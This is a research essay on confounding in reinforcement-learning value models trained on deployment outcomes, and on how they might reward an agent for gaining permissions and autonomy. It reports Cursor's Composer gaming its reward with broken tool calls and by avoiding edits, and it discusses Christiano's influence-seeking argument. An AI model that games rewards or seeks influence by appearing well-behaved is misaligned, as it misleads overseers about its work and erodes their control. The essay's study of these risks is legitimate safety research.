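# Competence, acquired influence and reward: confounding in value models trained on deployment outcomes

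## Value models, deployment outcomes and the worry about influence

In reinforcement learning, a value model, or critic, is a learned function that predicts how much reward is still to come from a given situation. Developers use its predictions to train the system that acts. Suppose a software company trains a coding agent this way. Customers start the agent on small repairs, with read-only access to their code. If the repairs hold up, they let it commit changes and later work on production servers with a larger computing budget. Otherwise, they leave its permissions unchanged. After a year, the company trains a critic on logs from several versions of the agent. In those logs, jobs that began with wide permissions ended well more often than those that began with narrow ones, so the critic learns to predict more reward when permissions are wide.

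That prediction can be accurate and still mislead. Wide permissions may help the agent finish its work, or they may have no effect and the better versions of the agent both finished more jobs and earned more trust. Competence would then be a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together even if neither affects the other. Competence here means how likely the agent is to succeed at a task with its access and resources held fixed. Permissions are a form of acquired influence: trust, permissions, resources or standing that an agent gains in use and that persist into later work. If the critic's predictions attach value to the permissions themselves, training on those predictions could push the agent towards actions that win permissions, including actions that do the customer no good.

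### The actor-critic loop

Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, describe the basic setting as a repeated exchange in which an agent observes a state, selects an action and receives a reward, and its environment moves to a new state. For the coding agent, the state includes the customer's request, the code, the conversation so far and the permissions in force. The reward is a number, such as 1 if the customer keeps the work and 0 if not. The policy is the trained system viewed as a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the total reward from some moment onward, often with later rewards discounted. A state's value is the average return the policy would collect from that state onward, and the critic estimates that average.

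*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) treats each token a language model generates (a word or a piece of one) as an action, and the text before it as the state. A critic can therefore make a new prediction at every token, even when the job's only reward comes at the end.

The advantage is an estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's average action in that state. If the critic predicts 0.6 at some point in a job and the job then succeeds, with a reward of 1, the simplest estimate gives the action taken at that point an advantage of 0.4. If the job fails, with a reward of 0, the advantage is −0.6. The sign determines whether training makes the action more or less likely, and the size determines how strongly. Most methods in use also include the critic's predictions for later states in the estimate, so errors in those predictions affect the update too.

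Training then goes round a loop:

1. The policy acts. It works through a job while the company records the states and actions.
2. The outcome arrives. Some result of real use, such as an edit that the customer keeps or a project that reaches completion, becomes a reward. Results of this kind are deployment outcomes.
3. The developers refit the critic, moving its predictions closer to the returns in the new records.
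4. The developers update the policy, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of the rest.

The changed policy goes back to work, and its behaviour produces the next batch of records.

Refitting the critic is ordinary curve fitting. Wei and colleagues, for instance, minimise the squared difference between the critic's prediction and the return that followed. The best prediction by this measure is the average return over all recorded states that the critic can't distinguish. This average doesn't show why the return was high. A critic could fit the coding company's logs as well as any function can and still predict higher returns for wide permissions, even if that difference would disappear were the company to assign permissions at random. Yet the policy update uses the critic's prediction as if it measured the situation's value to the policy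 now in training.

### Why live outcomes favour a critic

Developers can train a policy without a critic. The best-known method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its Composer 2 model with a method from the same family. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company samples a coding problem, simulates a group of rollouts (complete attempts) in a copy of a real session, and updates the model based on the quality of the solutions.

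In group comparison, every attempt starts from the same state with the same permissions, and comes from the same or nearly the same version of the policy. Differences in starting influence therefore cannot explain differences in reward within the group. A critic lacks this protection against confounding because it learns from jobs that different versions did for different customers, under whatever permissions those versions had by then.

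Live work seldom allows the comparison. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, point out that a deployed agent can sample its actions and their consequences only once per scenario, since nobody can simply reset a real environment. Gazi and colleagues add that when the environment includes people, experimentation may harm or burden them, or drive them away from the system. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) offers a partial solution for software, a method that forks the agent's actual environment and runs alternative attempts from the fork. Using the method beyond software engineering would require reliably restoring the environment's state, which a developer can do for a file system but not for a customer who remembers the first attempt.

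Long jobs make credit assignment harder still. Cursor's agents already produce rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* notes that one reward for a whole rollout is a noisy signal of which decision helped or hurt. In September 2026 the company launched a product that, according to Robbins and Lindh's *Introducing Projects*, keeps context over months of work. Customers will not commission the same months-long migration sixteen times, so a training algorithm cannot average over repeated attempts.

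When each job is attempted only once, a critic can estimate the baseline from other jobs instead of from repeated attempts. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They note that online settings often return feedback on a single attempt per prompt, so they train on one rollout at a time and rely on a carefully trained value model, which they update twice for every policy update. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, their method raised a model's score from 23.0% to 29.8%, while a stabilised form of GRPO reached 27.0%. They also tried a simpler baseline, the mean of the last eight rewards on the same prompt. It worked tolerably but much less well than the critic, and it requires prompts to recur. The method was used in training GLM-5.2, a large open model, but the paper tests online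 learning only in simulation.

A critic helps more when data are scarce. Wei and colleagues ran more than 1,200 training runs in simulated control tasks, mathematics and command-line work, and found that no method was best in every setting. Critics did better when each update used few attempts, and their advantage shrank as batches grew. In the command-line tasks, training with a critic on 128 attempts per update matched GRPO on 512 in about a quarter of the computing time, but at 2,048 attempts the methods tied. Longer and more complex tasks tended to increase the batch size at which the methods drew level. The researchers could rerun all of these environments at will. Still, long projects with real customers provide few attempts, each of them expensive, and critics did best when attempts were few.

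Developers who learn from live outcomes have a reason to use a critic, but they also have alternatives. Fallah and colleagues trained a model on a stream of single attempts to keep to its instructions while another model tried to talk it out of them. The untrained model succeeded 27.2% of the time. Training with a critic raised this to 49.0%, and a critic-free method using the same numerical rewards reached 43.9%, though results varied enough between runs that the gap means little. A third method, also without a critic, learned from textual feedback and reached 75.2%. The confounding problem in the value model arises only for developers who use a critic.

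### Training on real use, as it stands

Training on deployment outcomes is already a commercial practice. Cursor began with Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training Tab on which suggestions users accept and reject. In March 2026 the company reported doing something similar with Composer, its coding agent. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company serves a version of the model to users, turns their responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, runs evaluations to catch regressions, and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours, so a new version can go out several times a day. The cycle is short partly for a statistical reason, which is that the data become stale as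 the model in training diverges from the one that produced them.

In A/B tests, which give different users different versions, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often after this training. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but they were measured with real users. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether the training involves a critic.

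They do report two cases of reward hacking, where a model raises its measured reward in a way its developers did not intend. At first the company discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. The company fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the second, less obvious case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it never wrote could not lower its reward. Editing rates fell until the company noticed and changed the reward function.

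In both cases the behaviour raised the recorded reward. A spurious association in a critic would be a different fault. The reward could be accurate and the behaviour could do nothing to raise it, while the critic still predicted more reward after the behaviour. Monitoring for exploits of the reward function might not catch this.

Most of Composer's feedback currently arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours at a time, with users judging the complete outcome, and they are adapting the process to suit. Acquired influence starts to matter as tasks lengthen in this way, because an agent rewarded for a single accepted suggestion has no later work that wider permissions could affect.

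Few other developers are reported to train on live deployment feedback as Cursor does. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents a system that trains personal agents from users' replies and corrections while the agents are in use. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes the use of feedback in coding agents as still largely passive and offline, with developers mining old logs for the next round of training. Across reinforcement learning more widely, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts few production deployments, because many papers described as "real-world" report only simulations or tests on historical data. The confounding problem does not depend on how soon feedback is used, however. If the better versions of an agent also had wider permissions, a critic trained on old logs is exposed to the same correlation between competence and permissions as one trained on new logs.

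Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that reinforcement learning should continue after deployment wherever a system still receives a usable reward signal and its surroundings are too complex to master beforehand. In such settings, no policy the system can reach stays optimal forever, so the best systems never stop learning. One reason they give is that a deployed agent changes its own future circumstances. Their example is the ride-hailing company Lyft, where sending a driver to one passenger alters which matches are possible next. Lyft's system updates its value estimates from the outcomes of live matches, and the company credited it with over $30 million a year in extra revenue. This is a value model trained on deployment outcomes, although its values concern a marketplace rather than the algorithm's own standing. An agent changes its circumstances in much the same way when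 its good work leads a customer to widen its permissions.

Behdin and colleagues argue that a frozen policy degrades as the world changes, in reply to the objection that a fixed policy is safer because engineers can test it exhaustively before release. This is a reason to keep updating a policy, but it does not show that what a system learns from live outcomes will be sound. They limit their case to reward signals that people can trust, but a critic trained on such a signal may still be untrustworthy. For delayed rewards, they suggest that an agent may still learn from differences in value between the situations it passes through. This proposal is sensible, but the agent would depend most on the critic where outcomes are slowest to correct it.

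### Why influence in particular

Critics learn many accidental correlations, most of which would do little harm beyond wasted effort. The reason to single out influence comes from an argument by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) observes that machine learning searches over many policies and keeps those that perform well, and that a policy seeking influence would perform well because good performance is a good way to obtain influence. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would find such policies. Influence-seeking is more likely because many different goals lead to it, but training modifies successful policies gradually and might settle on roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to be an advantage. Once established, influence-seeking would be hard to remove. Early on, such systems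 would gain influence mostly by being useful, and if systems that seemed well-behaved were given more influence, seeming well-behaved would be the best strategy for getting it. A later essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, builds a similar idea into a causal graph, in which selection favours a pattern of cognition to the extent that its actions lead to influence through deployment. Christiano's argument requires a policy that already seeks influence for training to select, whereas with a confounded critic, training could start from a policy with no such tendency and reinforce influence-gaining actions one update at a time.

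Whether this happens in practice is unknown. No published experiment appears to have trained a critic on deployment outcomes and measured what it learned about influence, so the argument relies on results from related problems, derivations and worked examples. It compares the predicted gain from influence with the true effect. The predicted gain is the critic's value for a high-influence state minus its value for an otherwise identical low-influence state. The true effect is how much expected reward would change if someone intervened on influence and changed nothing else. In the coding company's case, the predicted gain could be large while the true effect was zero. The open questions are whether the critic's association between influence and reward is spurious and, if so, whether it still affects the policy.

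## Three causal structures behind the same correlation

At least three arrangements of cause and effect could produce the link between wide permissions and success in the coding company's logs. Statisticians draw such arrangements as graphs, in which an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Let C stand for competence, I for influence at the start of a job, and R for the reward from that job. The candidates are:

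- Confounding only (C → I and C → R). Better versions of the agent earn wide permissions and also finish more jobs. The permissions themselves do nothing.
- Effect only (I → R). Wide permissions help, because the agent has more tools or faces fewer interruptions. Customers grant them for reasons unconnected with how good the agent is.
- Both (C → I, C → R and I → R). Better versions earn wider permissions, and the permissions then help them finish.

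The arrow from C to I is shorthand for an indirect effect. Customers can't observe competence, so they adjust an agent's permissions based on whether its earlier jobs succeeded. Reward from past jobs therefore causes influence, but the graphs contain no cycle because I refers to influence at the start of a new job. Past and present success are correlated because nearly the same agent does the earlier jobs and the new one.

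### Conditioning and intervening

Conditioning and intervening are two ways to measure how well jobs go when permissions are wide. Conditioning means selecting the logged jobs that began with wide permissions and averaging their rewards. When reward is simply success or failure, the result is usually written P(R | I = wide). Intervening means giving every job wide permissions, whatever the customer would have chosen, and averaging the rewards that follow. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(R | do(I = wide)) for this. In a graph, the do-operator erases every arrow that points into I and leaves the other arrows in place, so competence no longer affects who gets wide permissions.

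If competence is the only common cause of influence and reward, both quantities are averages of the same success rates:

P(R | I) = Σ P(R | I, C) × P(C | I)

P(R | do(I)) = Σ P(R | I, C) × P(C)

Both sums run over the levels of competence and differ only in their weights. The conditional average weights each level by its share of the jobs that had the given permissions, while the interventional average weights it by its share of all jobs. When more competent agents are given wider permissions, they are overrepresented in wide-permission jobs, so the conditional average for those jobs is higher than the interventional one.

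A critic trained on logs learns the conditional average, and neither more logs nor a larger network will change that. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, places all standard machine learning at this level of association and stresses that we cannot in general answer questions about interventions from observational data, however much we have, without added causal assumptions. Fokoué gives the example of a model that classifies chest X-rays accurately by detecting hospital watermarks, which happened to correlate with disease in the training images, although removing a watermark would not cure the patient.

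Reinforcement learning logs contain something close to an experiment on the agent's actions, because the agent samples them with some randomness. But customers don't decide permissions at random.

The company can use the conditional average the critic has learned to forecast how many of next week's wide-permission jobs will end well, provided customers go on granting permissions as before, but that average is a poor basis for deciding whether to seek wider permissions. The smoking-lesion problem in decision theory illustrates the difference. In it, a lesion causes both a liking for cigarettes and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is therefore evidence of a higher cancer risk, but abstaining would not lower that risk. A causal decision theorist smokes, while someone who ranks acts by how welcome the news of them would be may abstain.

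### A worked example

To illustrate the confounding-only graph with invented figures, suppose the logs hold 1,000 runs of one job each, half from a competent version of the agent and half from a weak one. The agent acquires high influence in 80% of the competent runs and 20% of the weak ones. Competent runs succeed 90% of the time and weak runs 30% of the time, regardless of influence.

| Runs | Number | Successes | Success rate |
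|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, high influence | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| Weak, high influence | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Competent, low influence | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Weak, low influence | 400 | 120 | 30% |

If a critic's input includes influence but nothing that reveals competence, it predicts 0.78 for high-influence runs, since 390 of those 500 succeeded, and 0.42 for low-influence runs, since 210 of those 500 succeeded. The predicted gain from influence is 0.36.

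The true effect of high influence is zero. If the company gave high influence to all 1,000 runs, 450 of the competent ones and 150 of the weak ones would succeed, a success rate of 0.60. The rate would be the same if it gave them all low influence. The critic's arithmetic is still correct, since high influence is good evidence that the competent version is running and the critic gives that evidence the right weight.

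The size of the spurious gain depends on how well trust tracks competence. If customers granted permissions at random, the gain would be zero. If they judged perfectly, giving high influence to every competent run and no weak one, it would rise to 0.60. The confounding therefore gets worse as customers become more discerning, even though discerning customers are otherwise desirable. Customers don't need to be very discerning for the gain to be large. If each customer grants high influence after two successes in a row by the same version, 81% of competent runs and 9% of weak ones receive it, and the predicted gain is about 0.44.

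Now suppose the figures are 80% and 20% again, but high influence raises every run's chance of success by 0.10. With high influence, competent runs always succeed and weak runs succeed 40% of the time. The critic predicts 0.88 for high influence and still 0.42 for low, a difference of 0.46 when the true effect is 0.10. It correctly predicts that influence helps, but overestimates the effect by a factor of more than four.

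Influence could also do harm, for example because people correct an agent with wide permissions less. If influence lowers every run's chance of success by 0.10, the critic still predicts 0.68 with influence and 0.42 without it, a gain of 0.26.

The critic's fit can't reveal the problem, because each of the three graphs can generate the same pair of predictions. In the effect-only row below, all runs are equally competent and half get high influence by chance. The other two rows use the earlier figures of 80% and 20%.

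| Graph | Success of competent runs, low → high influence | Success of weak runs, low → high influence | Predicted gain | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding only | 90% → 90% | 30% → 30% | 0.36 | 0 |
| Both | 74% → 86% | 34% → 46% | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Effect only | 42% → 78% (all runs) | none | 0.36 | 0.36 |

In every row, 78% of high-influence runs and 42% of low-influence runs succeed. A critic that receives only influence as input would converge on the same two predictions in all three cases, with the same average error. Testing the critic on new logs from the same deployment would not distinguish the three cases.

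### The omitted-variable formula

When the relationships are linear, the error has a simple form. Suppose reward follows

R = a + bI + gC + e

where b is the true effect of influence, g is the effect of competence, and e is noise unrelated to either. Someone who fits a line to reward using influence alone gets a slope equal to the covariance of I and R divided by the variance of I. Substituting the equation for R into that covariance gives

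fitted slope = b + g × d, where d = Cov(I, C) / Var(I)

The term g × d is the omitted-variable bias. It multiplies the effect of the missing variable by how strongly that variable is associated with the one that remains. If influence has two levels, d is the difference in average competence between high-influence and low-influence runs. In the worked example, 80% of high-influence runs and 20% of low-influence runs are competent, so d is 0.6. The gap in success between competent and weak runs, g, is also 0.6. Their product is the spurious 0.36, and adding a true effect of 0.10 gives 0.46.

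The bias therefore arises only if competence affects reward and also varies with influence in the data. The first condition holds almost by definition. The second depends on how the logs were produced, particularly whether they mix agents of differing ability. The bias can also be negative. If customers gave the widest permissions on their hardest jobs, difficulty would be correlated with both high influence and failure, and a critic that could not detect difficulty would undervalue influence.

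A real critic is a neural network and need not be linear. If influence has only two levels and the critic has no other input, the formula is still exact, because a straight line passes through any two points. If the critic also receives the rest of the job's record, it may be able to partly predict competence, and only the part it can't predict will contribute to the bias.

The effect of influence can also differ between runs. Suppose wide permissions raise the success rate of competent runs by 0.10 and do nothing for weak ones, which might not know how to use them. The average true effect over all runs is then 0.05. The critic predicts a gain of 0.44, of which 0.36 comes from confounding, as before, and 0.08 is the real effect among runs that received high influence. The real effect is above average in this group because most of its runs were competent. So even a critic free of confounding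 could overstate what influence would do for a weaker agent if it learned mainly from cases where competent agents received influence.

### Autonomy and success in Claude Code

No developer appears to have published a critic's training logs together with a record of who granted which permissions and why. The nearest substitute is usage data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, some in its coding agent, Claude Code, and some through the API that outside developers use to build their own agents. The study trained no critic and assigned no reward, but it measured several things that resemble influence, such as how often users let the agent act without approval and how long it works before stopping. It measured success only for Anthropic's own staff.

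The staff figures fit the confounding-only graph and the graph with both arrows equally well. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3. On the confounding-only graph, newer models failed less, people noticed, and they left the agent alone more. On the graph with both arrows, leaving the agent alone may also have improved the work by reducing interruptions. The fall in interventions may be another sign of success rather than a measure of trust, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes gives people less to correct. The two figures also cover different work, since the success rate is only for the hardest tasks and the intervention figure is an average per session. Claude classified the tasks and judged the successes, and the staff had five months to get better at using the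 tool.

The trend continues in later internal data, but its cause remains unclear. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, and the rate at which staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude had fallen steadily for a year. These two measures overlap because a session counted as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without requiring corrections. Fewer corrections would therefore raise the success rate even if nothing else changed.

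That overlap matters for deployment rewards more generally. Suppose a developer rewards the agent for finishing without corrections and checks trusted agents less. Influence would then have a causal effect on reward, because intervening to increase it would raise the reward even if the quality of the work stayed the same. The critic would be estimating the reward correctly, so the problem would be in how the reward was designed.

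Other findings in the February study suggest that trust can change separately from the agent's competence. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, and the growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic points out that if autonomy depended purely on capability, each new model should have brought a jump. It suggests that power users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. Gradual adoption of each new model might also smooth the curve, so the absence of jumps is suggestive but does not settle the question.

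After mid-January the longest stretches became somewhat shorter. Anthropic's tentative explanations are that the number of users doubled by mid-February and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If these explanations are right, a change in who was using the agent, and for what, was enough to lower this measure of autonomy without the model getting worse.

Full auto-approval, where the user lets Claude Code act without approving each step, rose with the user's experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. This looks like users growing to trust an agent that stays much the same, but other factors may contribute. Manual approval is the default, so some of the rise may come from users discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start. Experienced users may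 also have had newer models in their later sessions. And people who found the agent unreliable presumably stopped well before their 750th session, so the users who remained would be those for whom it had worked.

Interruptions rose with experience too, from 5% of turns (stretches of agent work between a user's messages) among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic thinks new users rarely interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks. They gave the agent more freedom to act but also stopped it more often, so influence in these data isn't a single quantity. A critic could assign a positive value to auto-approval and a negative value to uninterrupted work, or the reverse, depending on which users and jobs were in its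 logs.

Developers can also change an agent's influence directly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not follow from capability. Anthropic made such a decision in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, in new sessions on several plans, the agent would no longer ask for permission at each step, and an automated classifier would check its actions instead. Users who had set their own default could keep it. For everyone else, the agent's freedom to act would increase on a set date, even if the underlying model did not improve.

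Even where users do decide, the permissions they grant may be weak evidence about the agent. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many were clicking through by reflex, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Reflexive approval makes d small in the omitted-variable formula, because weak and competent agents receive the same permission. Approval of plans might correlate more strongly with competence, and so confound a critic more.

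A randomised trial separates influence from being right more clearly than the usage data can. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of their judgement calls, they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Because the assignment was random, the agent's finding the better answer can't explain that rate of agreement. The analysts may still have deferred because of Claude's competence on other work. The trial also covered influence only within one analysis, whereas acquired influence has to persist into later jobs. The trial shows that people can follow an agent's advice for reasons other than the merit of that advice, but it doesn't show whether doing so improves outcomes.

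### Common causes on the user's side

Some factors that raise both influence and success belong to the user or the task, whereas competence is a property of the policy. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. Each prompt led to about five agent actions in typical novice sessions and twelve in expert ones. Verified success (a judgement of success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests) occurred in 15% of novice sessions, compared with 28 to 33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher. The success figures compare sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work, of similar value, by users in similar occupations.

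So an agent's freedom to act unsupervised and its success could rise together because some users know what they are doing. The evidence is limited because the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcripts, and Anthropic could not observe whether anyone went on to use the work. Still, a critic trained on these sessions might learn to value long runs of unsupervised action when the user's expertise was the cause of the success. A critic could detect that expertise from the conversation, but the agent's own competence may be much harder to infer from the state.

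Task difficulty has the opposite effect. In the February study, 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest API tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. The agent therefore had more autonomy on harder tasks, which usually fail more often. *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, from the technology news site The Decoder, reports that success on API requests fell from roughly 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for tasks over five hours. A critic that couldn't recognise hard tasks might learn from such data that autonomy predicts failure. The same usage figures could thus produce a spurious positive or negative value for influence, depending on whether users' skill or task difficulty varied more.

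### Whether influence raises reward

The evidence that autonomy itself helps is thin. Among companies on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Anthropic attributes this to less overhead and longer uninterrupted work, which is a plausible mechanism for an arrow from I to R. But these users chose auto mode, and people with well-tested code, suitable tasks or long experience of the agent had more reason to switch and would probably have shipped more anyway. Shipping more pull requests also doesn't show that more of the work was good.

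The evidence for an effect in the opposite direction is no firmer. The Decoder also reports that success fell much more slowly with task length on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, than on the API. The estimated length at which half of tasks fail was about 19 hours on Claude.ai and 3.5 hours on the API. The researchers attribute the gap to users being able to correct the agent during a conversation. If they are right, human involvement raises success, and an agent with enough influence to work undisturbed would do worse on long tasks. But people choose which tasks to bring to a chat and which to automate, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the tasks.

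None of these figures identifies the effect of influence on reward. Calculating it from logs would require success rates at each level of influence among equally competent runs, on comparable tasks and with comparable users. The staff data give success and interventions only as separate averages, and the figures on auto-approval and turn length are not linked to outcomes. The randomised trial randomised the agent's recommendation but not the agent's standing with the analysts. The change of default comes nearest to an intervention on influence, but Anthropic announced it a week before it took effect, so the announcement contains no results from it. Comparing outcomes before and after the change would not separate the effect of the wider freedom to act from the effects of the new classifier and any other changes to the product. A clean estimate would therefore require random assignment of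 permissions.

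## When competence varies in the data and the critic cannot see it

The worked example mixed jobs from a competent and a weak version of the agent in one log. The strongest objection to the argument so far is that a critic in ordinary use may never be trained on such a mixture. A value function is defined for one policy. If the developers train the critic only on that policy's jobs, the agent's overall competence is the same in every job, so it can't be correlated with influence. In the omitted-variable formula, d is then zero, and the spurious term disappears however much competence affects reward.

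In the worked example, each version succeeded equally often with high and low influence, so a critic trained on either version's log alone would predict no gain from higher influence. It would predict the 0.36 gain only if it were trained on the merged logs.

Many critics learn from something close to a single policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, trains both the policy and the critic on fresh samples from the current policy. *$V_0$* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional critic as tied to its policy in this way, so developers must keep retraining it as the policy changes.

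They also measured how well such a critic tracks a policy's improvement, by updating a conventional critic at every step while training three language models on mathematics problems. They tested whether the critic's predictions correctly ranked pairs of checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) on the same problem. The ranking was right 55% to 68% of the time in the standard test. On problems the critic had never trained on, it was right 30% to 51% of the time, so the predictions did not follow the policy's improvement there. A critic meant for one policy can still carry over what it learned from earlier ones.

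The objection is sound if the data come from one policy and that policy is equally competent everywhere. Deployment can break both conditions.

### What brings the variation back

The simplest case is a log pooled over several versions, like the one the coding company used after a year. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a critic for coding agents on 38,241 real conversations. They cut these into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's signal that it had finished. The outcomes they used were whether the user's project merged the resulting pull request and what fraction of the segment's code survived into the merged version. Only 6% of segments had a merge label and 4% had a code survival label. Developers with so few outcomes have a reason to pool versions, because training only on the newest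 one would mean discarding most of the outcomes. Benchmark tasks could not replace them, since critics trained only on those tasks predicted real outcomes no better than chance.

Wang and colleagues also report that critics trained only on success labels can overfit to one underlying language model. This might happen if a critic learned features specific to that model along with features of good work, but there are other possible explanations, and the study did not examine permissions. Their critic also scores a segment of work from its record rather than predicting reward at each step.

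A spread like the worked example's 30% and 90% is plausible. *PrimeSim* (2026), which introduces a robot simulator, tests eight versions of one type of robot policy from the same 300 starting states, and their success rates ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. The researchers chose the eight to differ clearly, so a range this wide is possible but not necessarily typical.

Versions of the agent can differ in their tools as well as their weights. If the developer gives the agent a better code-search tool, the same model will finish more jobs, and nobody will be able to tell why from a log that records only the model's name. For this purpose, tools that the developer supplies to every customer count as competence, while access that a customer grants counts as influence.

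Pooling data from different periods can also confound the critic, even if customers never judge the agent's competence. Customers may loosen permissions simply because they have used the agent for longer, which may partly explain why experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more often. If the agent improves over the same months, later jobs will have both wider permissions and more success.

Zhang and colleagues pooled about 247 checkpoints from each of three models and gave a value model a sample of past results from whichever checkpoint it was assessing. They proved that, if checkpoints differ in their average success rate, a value model can reduce its prediction error by learning those averages alone, without using any information about the problem. They considered this a shortcut and changed the training objective to suppress it. Their value model received direct evidence of competence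 through the past results. If a critic lacked such evidence, training would also favor using a proxy for competence. Permissions could be one such proxy, though the study did not test this.

Developers also reuse old data on purpose through experience replay, in which a system stores its past experience and trains on it repeatedly. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) found in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* that a larger store greatly improved some algorithms and left others unaffected, and that uncorrected n-step returns were especially useful. An n-step return adds up the next n recorded rewards and the learned value of the state that follows. It is uncorrected when those rewards count in full even though an older policy earned them. According to *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (2019), uncorrected returns make updates less noisy but the final value estimate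 less accurate. Part of that inaccuracy arises because the critic's estimates reflect the old policy's competence.

Developers can correct for this by giving more weight to old actions that the current policy would also be likely to take. Perfect weights would make the stored data look as if one policy had produced it all, which would remove differences in competence between policies. Standard corrections leave some bias, and *On the Convergence of Experience Replay in Policy Optimization* (2021) derives limits on it that depend on how far the policy has changed and on the age and volume of the replayed data.

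A small share of old data can matter if the policy has improved a lot. If the worked example had 900 runs from the competent version and only 100 from the weak one, high-influence runs would succeed 88% of the time and low-influence runs 72%, so the predicted gain would be about 0.17. Nearly half the original error remains because 80 of the 100 weak runs are in the low-influence group, which has only 260 runs in total.

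Data from neighbouring versions are much less of a problem. Phasic Policy Gradient, a relative of PPO described in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025), periodically refits the critic on batches from several successive policies. If two such policies succeed on 61% and 60% of the same jobs, the spurious gain cannot exceed 0.01, even if customers grant wide permissions only to one of them. Pooling versions from a five-hour period is therefore close to harmless, though pooling a year of versions may not be.

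Even a fixed policy is more competent at some jobs than others. An agent may be excellent with web applications and poor with thirty-year-old banking software. Suppose one version of the agent succeeds on 90% of jobs for half its clients, who grant it wide permissions on 80% of jobs, and on 30% of jobs for the other half, who grant them on 20%. These are the same figures as in the worked example, but "competent" and "weak" now describe the fit between agent and client. The critic would predict the same gain of 0.36, and the fixed-policy objection would not apply.

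The critic is better placed here because it can read the client's code and requests. Garcin and colleagues found signs that critics pick up this kind of information. In a set of computer-generated video games, they gave the critic its own network instead of having it share one with the policy. The critic's representation then held 35% more information about which training level was being played, while the policy's held 20% less. A critic might likewise learn to recognise individual clients, at least those that appear often in its data.

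### Screening off

A critic that can recognise competence has less use for influence as a clue. One variable screens off another when anyone who knows the first would learn nothing more about the outcome from the second. In the confounding-only graph, competence screens off influence:

P(R | I, C) = P(R | C)

The worked example has this property, so a critic with the true level of competence in its input would predict no gain from influence.

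Partial knowledge helps less than one might expect. Suppose the critic can see a signal of competence, such as the quality of the agent's first few edits, that is right 80% of the time for each version. Suppose also that its errors have nothing to do with influence. The 1,000 runs then divide like this:

| Signal | Influence | Competent runs | Weak runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
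| Competent | High | 320 | 20 | 294 of 340 | 86.5% |
| Competent | Low | 80 | 80 | 96 of 160 | 60.0% |
| Weak | High | 80 | 80 | 96 of 160 | 60.0% |
| Weak | Low | 20 | 320 | 114 of 340 | 33.5% |

For either signal, the difference between high and low influence is about 0.26, so the signal removes only about a quarter of the original 0.36.

The spurious gain remains this large because influence is also a signal of competence that is right 80% of the time, so the critic now has two equally accurate signals and uses both. In general, the spurious gain equals the difference in success rate between the versions (0.6 here) multiplied by how much influence still shifts the probability that the competent version is acting. If the other signal is right 90% of the time, the predicted gain is 0.17. At 95% it is 0.10, and at 99% it is 0.02.

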